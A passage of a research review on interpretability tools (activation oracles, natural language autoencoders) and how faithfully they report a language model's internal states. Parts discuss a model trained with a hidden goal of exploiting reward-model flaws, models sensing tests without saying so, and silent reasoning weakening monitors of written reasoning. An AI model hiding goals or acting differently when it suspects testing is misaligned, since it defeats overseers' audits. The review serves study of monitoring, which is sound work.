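Li and colleagues next removed the problem of unfamiliar words. They made a larger invented dataset of 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute, and taught it to a target. They also trained the interpreter on part of this dataset before its usual LatentQA training, then tested it on people not in that part. For comparison, they trained a probe on the target's activations for 160 people and tested it on the other 40.

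Li and colleagues then replaced the target with an ordinary Llama that had not learned about the invented people. They argue that a faithful interpreter would score zero in this case.

| Attribute | Taught target: probe | Taught target: Patchscopes | Taught target: trained interpreter | Untaught target: Patchscopes | Untaught target: trained interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 18% | 18% | 20% | 24% | 12% |
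| Food | 38% | 35% | 25% | 38% | 45% |
| Drink | 30% | 33% | 33% | 34% | 28% |
| Music genre | 20% | 47% | 23% | 42% | 23% |
| Sport | 25% | 34% | 15% | 35% | 26% |
| Board game | 20% | 43% | 28% | 50% | 28% |
| Average | 25% | 35% | 24% | 37% | 27% |

Once the interpreter had learned about the invented world, its scores rose from zero to between 15 and 47 percent. Both averages were slightly higher with a target that had not learned about that world. They should have been lower if the interpreter had been getting the facts from the target, so the rise from zero does not show that an interpreter can read facts from a target once it has the vocabulary to express them.

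### How much guessing could explain

The argument that a faithful interpreter would score zero assumes that it stays silent or admits ignorance when it finds nothing. An interpreter that has learned the ten possible values and has to give an answer will sometimes be right by luck. If the values are equally common, one random guess is right 10 percent of the time. With $n$ independent guesses, the chance that at least one is right is

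$$1 - 0.9^n$$

Seven independent random guesses among the ten values would include the correct one 52 percent of the time, which is higher than any score in the table, and 32 guesses would include it 97 percent of the time. The 32 outputs of Patchscopes are not independent, and many may contain none of the ten values. Still, guessing could easily account for scores between 24 and 50 percent.

The trained interpreter gets only one try, so guessing evenly among ten values can't explain its average of 27 percent. Guessing might explain it if some values were more common than others. If 45 percent of the people shared a favorite food, an interpreter that always named that food would match the score of 45 percent. Li and colleagues do not report how common each value was.

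They checked for guessing in the shuffled version, where Patchscopes had scored 24 percent on sports and 27 percent on board games. They asked an ordinary Llama each question 32 times without any activations and counted the question as correct if any attempt was right. It scored 19 percent on both topics, and they concluded that Patchscopes had probably benefited from its many tries. They report no similar check for the untaught target.

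The experiment therefore shows that the interpreter can score as high as 50 percent when the target knows nothing, but not that it recalled what it had learned about each person. It may only have learned which foods exist in the invented world. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by grading each answer against the facts about a different, randomly chosen person. The score would fall if the interpreter was recalling facts about individuals, and stay about the same if it was naming common values. In either case, the interpreter would be answering from its own knowledge instead of the target's.

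The probe's average of 25 percent could likewise reflect either information in the activations or the frequency of the most common values. If the activations contain few of the facts, the interpreter's poor results are partly due to the test, since no method could have read facts that were not there.

In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, some information clearly came from the target. The target read a description of one of the shuffled people, ending with "Their name is", and the interpreter had to supply the name. An interpreter that had learned only the name-typical version gave part of the right name in up to 14 percent of cases, but never when the target had also learned only that version. Only the target differed, so the interpreter's own knowledge can't explain the result.

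However, the interpreter never gave a full name, and it succeeded mostly with activations from the last few layers, when the target was about to produce the first name anyway. Li and colleagues point out that inserting such an activation into the same layer of a near-identical model amounts to letting the target finish its own computation.

For future tests, they suggest collecting inputs to which the target and the interpreter respond differently, then checking whether the interpreter changes its answer when it receives the target's activations. These inputs would draw on ordinary knowledge, so the tests would not need invented people.

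### Interpreters with broader training

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether activation oracles, with their larger and more varied training, would do better. The original PersonaQA was not public, so they built their own shuffled version with 100 people and 500 texts about each. They trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, never on the PersonaQA facts, and then applied them to copies of those models that had learned the facts.

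On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without training to about 14 percent with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, accuracy reached 35 percent. Oracles with narrower training did about as well on Claude, so the full mixture does not explain the higher score. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Claude may have stored the facts differently, or that differences in how they trained its oracles mattered.

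These results are better than those of Li and colleagues' trained interpreter, which scored between 0 and 8 percent on shuffled facts. They are also hard to explain by name stereotypes, because Karvonen and colleagues made sure the shuffling moved every value to a different position in the list. But the untrained model is not an ideal baseline, because training also teaches a model to answer briefly and choose plausible answers, which could raise its score without any access to the target. A better comparison would give the trained oracle the same questions without activations.

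Guessing is less of a problem here than when each attribute has ten values. Karvonen and colleagues note that often only three to five of the 100 people shared a value, so an interpreter that always named that value would be right 3 to 5 percent of the time. More people may have shared the popular sports. The 35 percent on Claude is well above what such guesses would usually achieve, but the 14 percent on open models is less clearly so.

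### Same words, different internal states

Researchers can also test for text inversion by keeping the words the same and changing the target's state. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3, a reasoning model, 25 pairs of math problems, each with one complete version and one that lacked necessary information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They then looked in the model's reasoning for phrases that fit either version, such as "That means we only need to".

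An oracle received the activations for the same phrase from both versions of the problem and had to judge whether information was missing. It gave both versions the same judgment in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information 59 percent of the time when the problem was complete, and it never identified what was missing. The oracle may have ignored the difference between the target's states, or the activations at these few words may not have contained it.

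Another of their tests asked the oracle to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target had produced it. The oracle gave 10 and 12 for every problem, including one whose answer was −8,369. A proxy who gave the same income for everyone would provide no information about the target, however confident the answers. Jakkli and colleagues caution that they did not examine the oracle's full list of possible answers, and that the correct number might still have ranked high on it.

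Jakkli and colleagues found a clearer case of own-belief substitution with politically censored subjects. Qwen3 has learned about the Tiananmen Square protests but often refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. When an oracle reports what Qwen3 is hiding, the facts might come from the activations or from the oracle's own knowledge, since the oracle is a modified copy of Qwen3. When the researchers removed the activations and asked again, the oracle revealed censored information more readily than before, apparently because its training had weakened its own censorship. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a conference paper on these tests, recommends removing the activations as a standard check.

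An oracle may be using text inversion even when it responds to a change in the target. In one problem, the target checked that 17 × 23 = 391 using an algebraic identity and then stopped to reconsider. Jakkli and colleagues edited the target's reasoning so that it checked the last digit instead, and gave the oracle activations from the same tokens (". Wait,") in both versions. The oracle correctly described the change, but "units digit" appeared just before those tokens in the edited version, and activations carry information about earlier text. Every time the oracle correctly updated its answer in this experiment, it repeated a word from just before the tokens it had received.

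*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 tests into a benchmark, AObench, designed to be harder to pass by text inversion. One test presents the same tokens from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. The test rules out answers based only on those tokens but not answers based on the text before them, as the units-digit example shows.

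Bauer and colleagues also changed how they trained the oracle. They had another language model split a target's written reasoning in two and write questions about the later part that would be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part but might be answerable from its activations. Replacing the original LatentQA questions with these raised the average AObench score from .244 to .310, where zero is chance. Further changes, such as supplying activations from several layers, raised it to .435.

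The gains show that better training can improve oracles on these tests, but not how much of the score depends on activations. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same questions, giving it the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well. They are unsure of this result and do not treat it as strong evidence.

A text-only baseline is also limited when the target is an unaltered copy of the model the interpreter started from. The interpreter can compute much the same activations itself by reading the target's text, so a strong baseline score might come from the same internal information that the researchers wanted to detect. If the target has had further training that the interpreter has not, the interpreter can no longer reproduce the target's state from the text alone.

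### Three targets reading the same text

In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of each of four models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word was "moon" for one copy, "ship" for another and "snow" for the third. All three copies read exactly the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and the same interpreter, trained only on the original model, described their activations.

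The descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12 to 25 percent of token positions, and a word belonging to another copy at no more than 2.8 percent. Neither text inversion nor the interpreter's own beliefs can explain this difference, because the text and the interpreter were the same each time. The interpreter must have received information about the secret word from the target's activations.

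This is stronger evidence of access to a target's own knowledge than the PersonaQA scores, but the task is easier in some respects. A model that constantly gives hints about the moon is likely to represent the moon while it reads a question about its secret. Karvonen and colleagues' targets had to learn 600 facts about 100 people, few of which would be useful to a model reading a name. The success with secret words therefore doesn't show that interpreters can describe everything that further training has taught a model. Even in this task, the interpreter missed the secret word at most positions.

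Asking the same question repeatedly can help identify reliable answers. On a similar secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time. When they asked ten times per item and kept only answers on which at least eight attempts agreed, 94.3 percent of those answers were right, though only 19.4 percent of the items remained. But consistency would have been misleading in the arithmetic test, where the oracle kept repeating the same wrong numbers.

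An interpreter can also fail to report something that the activations contain. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training can make an oracle worse at reporting a particular concept while it still reports others. The concept remained detectable inside the oracle, so the information reached the oracle but not its answer. An oracle's failure to report a concept is therefore weak evidence that the target does not represent it, even if the oracle does well on other concepts.

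### When the target's own answers change with the question

Researchers could also judge an interpreter by the target's self-report, but Karvonen and colleagues found that self-reports can depend heavily on the format of the question. Their PersonaQA targets correctly answered over 80 percent of open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" They correctly answered only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions, such as whether her favorite sport was hockey, where guessing would get 50 percent.

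Suppose researchers used these yes-or-no answers to judge an interpreter. Let the interpreter be right on a share $q$ of the questions, and suppose its errors are unrelated to the target's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

$$0.55q + 0.45(1-q) = 0.45 + 0.10q$$

An interpreter that answers at random would agree with the target 50 percent of the time, and a perfect one 55 percent, so agreement would hardly distinguish them. Most of the perfect interpreter's apparent errors would be the target's errors.

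Karvonen and colleagues saw a version of this problem. On yes-or-no questions about the invented people, the oracles for Llama and Qwen were more accurate than the targets whose activations they read. Some of the oracles' correct answers would have counted as mistakes if they had been graded against the targets' answers.

They suggest that the targets may not have stored the facts robustly, which could also explain the oracles' low scores on open questions. The oracles' advantage on yes-or-no questions suggests instead that the activations contained information the targets failed to use. Both could be true if the information was present but weak.

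Accuracy can also underestimate what a model knows if the model favors one answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen often answered "No" whatever the question. In a test of whether a target had adjusted its reasoning to please the user, the original oracle was right only 50 percent of the time. But across all pairs of one true case and one false case, it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the true case 83 percent of the time. This measure, called AUC, is 50 percent for a model with no information.

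Bauer and colleagues argue that the preference for "No" largely explains why Jakkli and colleagues found oracles close to chance on such tasks. That can't be the full explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC of only 60 percent. The difference between the two teams' results may come from the models, the examples, or how each team calculated AUC. A similar preference for one answer could have lowered the PersonaQA targets' scores on yes-or-no questions.

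The wording of a question can also change an interpreter's answer. In one test by Li and colleagues, the target had read about a New Zealand coin, and the trained interpreter correctly named the New Zealand dollar when asked for the official currency. When the researchers added that the currency must be the shekel, it replied, "The official currency is indeed the Shekel." A researcher who suspects a particular answer can therefore lead the interpreter to report it by mentioning it in the question.

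Open questions are a better guide to what these PersonaQA targets learned, but they still leave it unclear whether a target learned some of the facts. A target that answers 80 percent of the questions correctly may never have learned the facts behind the other 20 percent. An interpreter that accurately reported those gaps would lose points on a test that assumes the target knows everything in its training texts. Researchers can avoid this by first asking the target about each fact in several formats, then testing the interpreter only on facts the target consistently gets right.

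## Checking free-text explanations claim by claim

Tests like PersonaQA have an answer key because researchers choose both the facts and the questions. A natural language autoencoder receives no question and generates a few short passages about an activation. A single explanation can name the right topic, quote a sentence that was not in the target model's input, and predict how the text will continue. To judge an explanation, researchers split it into claims and check each one against the input text.

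### How the autoencoder learns

The interpreter and the reconstructor, the second model that rebuilds the activation from the explanation, both start as copies of the target, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimize the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

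Here $h$ is an activation scaled to length one, $z$ is an explanation that the interpreter $V$ writes for it, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. In the version for open models, each training step works as follows.

1. The interpreter writes several explanations of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each of them.
3. The training algorithm makes the interpreter more likely to write explanations like those with the smallest errors.
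4. It also adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors on these explanations.

The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

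The loss does not depend on whether an explanation is true or even readable. An interpreter that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense at first, and some early runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Training on the reconstruction reward then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty term penalizes the interpreter for moving far from its starting style.

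### Where outside beliefs can enter

Claude writes the starting summaries from the text, without seeing any activations. The prompt asks it to work out what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this "deliberately leads the witness". The interpreter therefore first learns to write what Claude guesses another model would think. The researchers say this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. To limit these biases, they mostly used ordinary text instead of chats, where Claude would have had to guess the thoughts of an assistant much like itself.

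The interpreter also has its own knowledge. In one audit, the target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. The target had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional University of Oxford study. The autoencoder's training text contained none of these documents, but its explanations sometimes named the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that training the autoencoder drew out knowledge the target already had.

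However, the interpreter had started as a copy of this target, so it had also learned about the study and could have named it from its own knowledge. One result suggests the activations did matter. Autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention reward models in this way, although they often described the target's particular biases. A more direct test would give the same interpreter activations from an ordinary Haiku model and check whether it still named the study.

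Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a more general form of the problem in the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. Researchers train a "reporter" to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers, so the researchers can train it only on cases that people understand.

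The reporter might learn to translate what the AI knows, or to work out what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both strategies give the right answers in training, but they differ when a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI's internal state may represent the theft, but a reporter that simulates the viewer reports that the diamond is safe. Such cases are disagreement items, and the training data contain none.

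A natural language autoencoder seems to avoid this problem, because its reward comes from the activation instead of from human answers. But the reward can't tell a true statement from a false one that is equally informative. Let $g$ be any fixed, reversible change of wording, such as swapping "Canberra" and "Melbourne" wherever they occur. A new reconstructor $R'$ that undoes the swap before applying $R$ has exactly the same error:

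$$\lVert h - R'(g(z))\rVert^2 = \lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

In practice, the reconstructor starts as a language model that knows what the words normally mean, which somewhat favors ordinary usage. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much the reward corrects a bad start.

### Starting from false guesses

One group of researchers changed the starting summaries and retrained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's released code. They first added Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed to every summary, in the same words each time. Training on the reconstruction reward removed the sentence from all explanations within 100 of about 780 steps. When they asked Claude to include a love of Carthage in its summaries, training reduced mentions of the city to 9 percent of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6 percent after 200. An opinion that is the same for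 every activation gives the reconstructor no information and takes up space.

Claude was then asked for statements that were related to the text but false. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged the interpreter's claims against the text, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text and allowing partial credit.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before training on the reward | 0.61 | 0.33 |
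| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before training on the reward | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. The reward made its explanations only slightly more truthful, and made the normal autoencoder's explanations less truthful.

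Even in the false summaries, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of the high FVE. In a side experiment, an autoencoder trained only on the part of each summary about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. The results also come from one small model and 20,000 documents. Still, they show that an explanation can have a high FVE and make false claims.

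The Carthage result offers only limited reassurance about own-belief substitution. An interpreter's belief about Australia appears in its explanations of text about Australia, so it helps the reconstructor identify the topic even if the target believes something else. The reward therefore does not train the interpreter to leave that belief out.

### Anthropic's measurements of confabulation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract from its explanations the claims that the text could confirm or refute. The text supported 64 percent of claims about themes, 28 percent of claims about named people or things, and 24 percent of claims about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named the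 *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage did not mention.

They also compared explanations of the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true, so they recommend reading explanations for themes and giving more weight to repeated claims. Repetition is weaker evidence against own-belief substitution, because an interpreter with a firm belief about a subject could repeat it wherever the subject comes up. Survey proxies who rely on a general impression also give answers that are too consistent with each other.

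The reconstructor provides another check. Deleting a true claim from an explanation increased reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences appeared only on average, so the method is unreliable for checking any single claim.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although it might be expected to fall if true claims help the reconstructor more. False claims may survive because they carry information. For example, several wrong names that each resemble the right one could help the reconstructor more than a single vague phrase. Rewriting explanations to remove contradictions lowered the FVE substantially. Translating them into French or shuffling their parts hardly lowered it, so the interpreter was probably not using a hidden code.

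### Three judges

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) distinguished how useful an explanation is from whether its claims are true. They used one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three judges, each given different material.

| Judge | Material | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | The explanation and a question with possible answers | How well the explanation allows the judge to answer |
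| Source support | The explanation and the text | The share of claims that the text contradicts or does not support |
| Writing | The explanation | The number of unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages |

One text stated that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the singer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then the surname as Gellell, then the full name as Tracy Ellzell. The source-support judge flagged the invented names, and the writing judge flagged the contradiction between them. Two of the wrong surnames resemble the right one, so the interpreter probably received some information about it.

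Lek and colleagues applied the judges to the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models.

| Target | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation taken up by such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 93% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 83% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 76% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 76% | 57% |

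The utility judge also picked the text's real continuation from ten options 96.6 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the target. Explanations can be this useful despite their false claims because many of the questions concern topic, sentiment or grammar, and a false detail on the right theme can still help the judge answer correctly.

A harder test used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". It measured the ratio between the probability of the correct answer given the right explanation and its probability given the explanation of the other text. During training, the average natural logarithm of this ratio rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 to between 1.2 and 2.4, so the explanations were becoming more informative about the particular text. A logarithm of 1.2 corresponds to a ratio of about 3.3, and 2.4 to a ratio of about 11.

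To see whether they were also becoming less reliable, Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models and combined two of their measures into an index:

$$I(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{C(t)}{C(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

Here $C$ is the share of unsupported or contradicted claims at training step $t$, and $D$ is the number of writing defects per explanation. The index's correlation with the FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

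These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other. The index also depends mostly on writing defects. Suppose, roughly in line with the paper's figures, that unsupported claims rise from 72 to 83 percent and writing defects from 0.6 to 1.5 per explanation. The index then rises from 1 to about 1.83, with about nine-tenths of the increase coming from the defects. The evidence that confabulation itself grows is the rise of up to 11 percentage points in unsupported claims. This agrees with the experiment on Qwen's starting guesses but not with the flat rate that Anthropic found on its Claude models.

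### A reward for more than the average

Lek and colleagues argue that the usual reward ignores some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But left and right cancel out, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before. For activations of length one, the lowest possible average error given an explanation $z$ is

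$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. This average is zero with or without the word "horizontal", so the error is 2 in both cases and the interpreter earns nothing for a correct statement.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a blurred copy of the activation, and has it remove the blur. If the blurred copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" identifies "right" as the source and earns a reward. The next table compares the usual method with Flow-NLA on the same three models.

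| Target and method | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, usual | 80% | 84% | 1.63 |
| Qwen, Flow-NLA | 80% | 72% | 0.99 |
| Gemma, usual | 84% | 78% | 1.38 |
| Gemma, Flow-NLA | 84% | 61% | 0.89 |
| Apertus, usual | 78% | 81% | 1.50 |
| Apertus, Flow-NLA | 78% | 73% | 0.75 |

The explanations remained about as useful for questions about the text, but predictions of whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification became slightly worse on Qwen and Apertus. Most of the improvement came from preventing an increase in unsupported claims during training. These claims stayed near or below their starting level, so a clear majority of claims still lacked support. The new reward does not check claims against the text either, and Lek and colleagues note that it may still favor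 unsupported wording.

### What the source text cannot settle

Unsupported claims can arise in at least three ways, including own-belief substitution. Another is generic filling-in, where the interpreter adds whatever is usual in texts of that kind, much as a survey proxy falls back on a base rate. A third is invention, where it produces a specific detail that reflects neither its own beliefs nor what is typical of such texts.

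Suppose a target has learned, wrongly, that Melbourne is the capital of Australia. It reads "The delegates met in Australia's capital", and an interpreter describes its activation. A judge with only the sentence and the explanation might reach these verdicts:

| Claim | What it is | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| They met in Melbourne | A true report of the target's false belief | Contradicted or unsupported |
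| They met in Canberra | Own-belief substitution | Supported, if the judge uses general knowledge |
| They met in a conference hotel | Generic filling-in | Unsupported |
| Ellen Marsh chaired the meeting | Invention | Unsupported |

The judge would reject the only accurate description of the target and might accept the substitution. A measured confabulation rate can therefore overstate or understate unfaithfulness, and it does not distinguish between causes.

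Further tests could separate the causes. If the interpreter invented a name, the name should change when it writes a new explanation of the same activation. If a conference hotel is generic filling-in, unrelated models should also mention one when they guess details of the meeting. If the interpreter substituted its own knowledge when it wrote "Canberra", it should give the same answer when asked about Australia's capital without an activation, but so would most other models. Researchers would therefore need an interpreter with an unusual belief to distinguish substitution from generic filling-in.

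Two of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies contain claims that a check against the text would wrongly reject. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The explanation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit, which had not appeared in the text, but the claim was correct about the model's plan, since the model went on to end the couplet with "rabbit".

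In the other, an early version of the same model answered an English message in Russian. Long before the reply began, explanations of the model's activations described the user as someone whose real language was Russian. Nothing in the message supported this description, but it apparently matched how the model represented the user. In five conversations where the model switched languages, the explanations repeatedly named the language it would switch to and almost never named other foreign languages. The team later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language.

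Most unsupported claims are probably not of this kind. A false quotation or a wrong surname is a claim about the text, so a reader can refute it by checking the text. This check doesn't work for claims about what the target believes, expects or intends, which are also the claims auditors most want to read.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the rabbit explanation by intervening in the model. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation and changed related words to match, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. With a strong enough change, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked cleanly only about half the time. The result shows that the reconstructor can turn words into changes that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the original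 explanation was correct, because adding a "mouse" direction might promote that word whatever the model had planned.

### How confident an interpreter should be

Users of an interpreter could ignore many false claims if it indicated which answers were uncertain. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways to measure an interpreter's confidence, using four activation oracles and target models that hinted at one of 20 secret words without writing it. The table gives the range of results across the four oracles for three of these methods. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right. AUC is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

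| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle states a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 56–78 points | 40–53% |
| Agreement among 20 answers to the same question | 22–43% | 6–18 points | 72–89% |
| Probabilities when the oracle must choose among the 20 words | 53–65% | 8–13 points | 92–96% |

Stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One oracle reported 100 percent confidence in both a right and a wrong answer about the word "blue", whereas agreement among repeated answers was 75 percent for the right answer and 10 percent for the wrong one.

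Almost all wrong free-text answers contained none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, often taking the word from the question. When they had to choose from the list, they picked the right word in a third to a half of these cases, so their generic answers had hidden information they had received. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of possible answers and must rely on agreement.

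These results cover a task in which the oracle has no belief of its own about the answer. Its training doesn't favor "moon" over "ship" as a target's secret word, so without information from the activations its answers tend to be generic or to vary. But an oracle asked about Australia's capital might answer "Canberra" 20 times out of 20, whatever the target believes. Agreement among its answers would then measure how firmly the oracle holds its own belief, and calibration on secret words would not reveal this.

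### Training against invented details

Zhao and colleagues distinguish answers that are too general, such as "an award ceremony was held", from answers with the wrong date or host. Their system rebuilds the text from an activation, and a separate model answers questions from the result. The system learns by comparing better and worse reconstructions of the same text. They tested it on 250 one-sentence summaries of medical notes, a type of text it had not seen in training. The table compares it with three interpreters that answer questions directly.

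| | Direct interpreters | Zhao and colleagues' system, before comparison training | After comparison training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patient name | 1–9% | 0% | 3% |
| Invented patient name | 87–99% | 6% | 10% |
| Age within two years | 32–39% | 49% | 27% |
| Correct sex | 99–100% | 96% | 70% |
| Correct main complaint | 46–52% | 38% | 51% |
| Correct additional finding | 1–4% | 11% | 12% |

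The system invented far fewer names, but it mostly left names out and rarely recovered the right ones. Omission is a safer failure because users can see that something is missing. The improvement probably came from separating reading from answering. A direct interpreter asked for a name tends to supply one, while the separate model can find that the rebuilt text contains no name. The comparison training did not cause the improvement, since the share of invented names was already 6 percent before it and then rose slightly.

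Comparison training helped with the main complaint but reduced accuracy on age and sex. The 70 percent accuracy for sex is no better than that of a model scored without any information about the patient. In a separate test, rewarding only the general meaning raised the score for meaning from 0.25 to 0.36 but lowered the match of names and numbers from 0.23 to 0.20. Users therefore have to decide which kinds of error they can accept.

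### Use in monitoring

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6, partly to detect when the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the explanation for any token referred to a test. They flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these the model never mentioned a test in writing. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

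The share of flagged responses fell when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts more realistic, and it moved in the expected direction when they directly strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested. The measure therefore contains some information about the target. But with 50 explanations per response, a false alarm in one explanation per thousand would wrongly flag about 5 percent of responses. An interpreter might also infer from traces of the text that the situation looks like a test, even if the target had not drawn that conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

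Writing an explanation for every token is also impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, because each explanation takes about 500 tokens to write.

The need for such tools has grown as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which makes monitors that read only written reasoning less dependable. In Lindsey's view, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its priorities toward research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including ways to detect misaligned behavior that a model does not put into words.

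## Comparing a model's account of itself with another model's account

Researchers can check a claim about what a model will do next against the model's behavior, but not against the text it has read. To test whether a model has privileged information about itself, they train it to predict its own behavior (self-prediction) and train a different model on the same examples to predict the first model's behavior (cross-prediction). Only the predictor changes, and both are scored against what the first model does. If that model predicts itself better than an equally capable outsider does, it has something the outsider lacks.

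Most later studies take this design from *Looking Inward*, in which Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should reply "u" when asked for the second character of its response. The models had to reply without written reasoning. Each was trained on about 30,000 examples and tested on other datasets.

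| Target | Predicts itself | Other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

General ability can't explain the results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More training probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

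Binder and colleagues then changed the self-trained GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent, so it had not just memorized facts about its old behavior.

The advantage did not extend to every task. Llama was 74.5 percent accurate at predicting whether it would switch answers when a user asked "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o was 76.5 percent accurate at predicting this about Llama. Models also failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use self-simulation, in which a model internally computes its answer and then reads off the property, which it can do for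 one word but not for a whole review.

### The objection from similarity

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it could predict itself best just by saying what a model of its kind would do. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this explanation on 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training.

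They measured each model's preference between two similar sentences in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities that the model gave to the sentences. The other was the model's answer to a question such as which sentence is better English. They analyzed 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5 percent of the models disagreed. For every two models $A$ and $B$, they correlated $A$'s stated preferences with $B$'s direct ones. In simplified form, they then fitted

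$$r_{AB} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{similarity}(A,B) + \beta_2\,[A = B]$$

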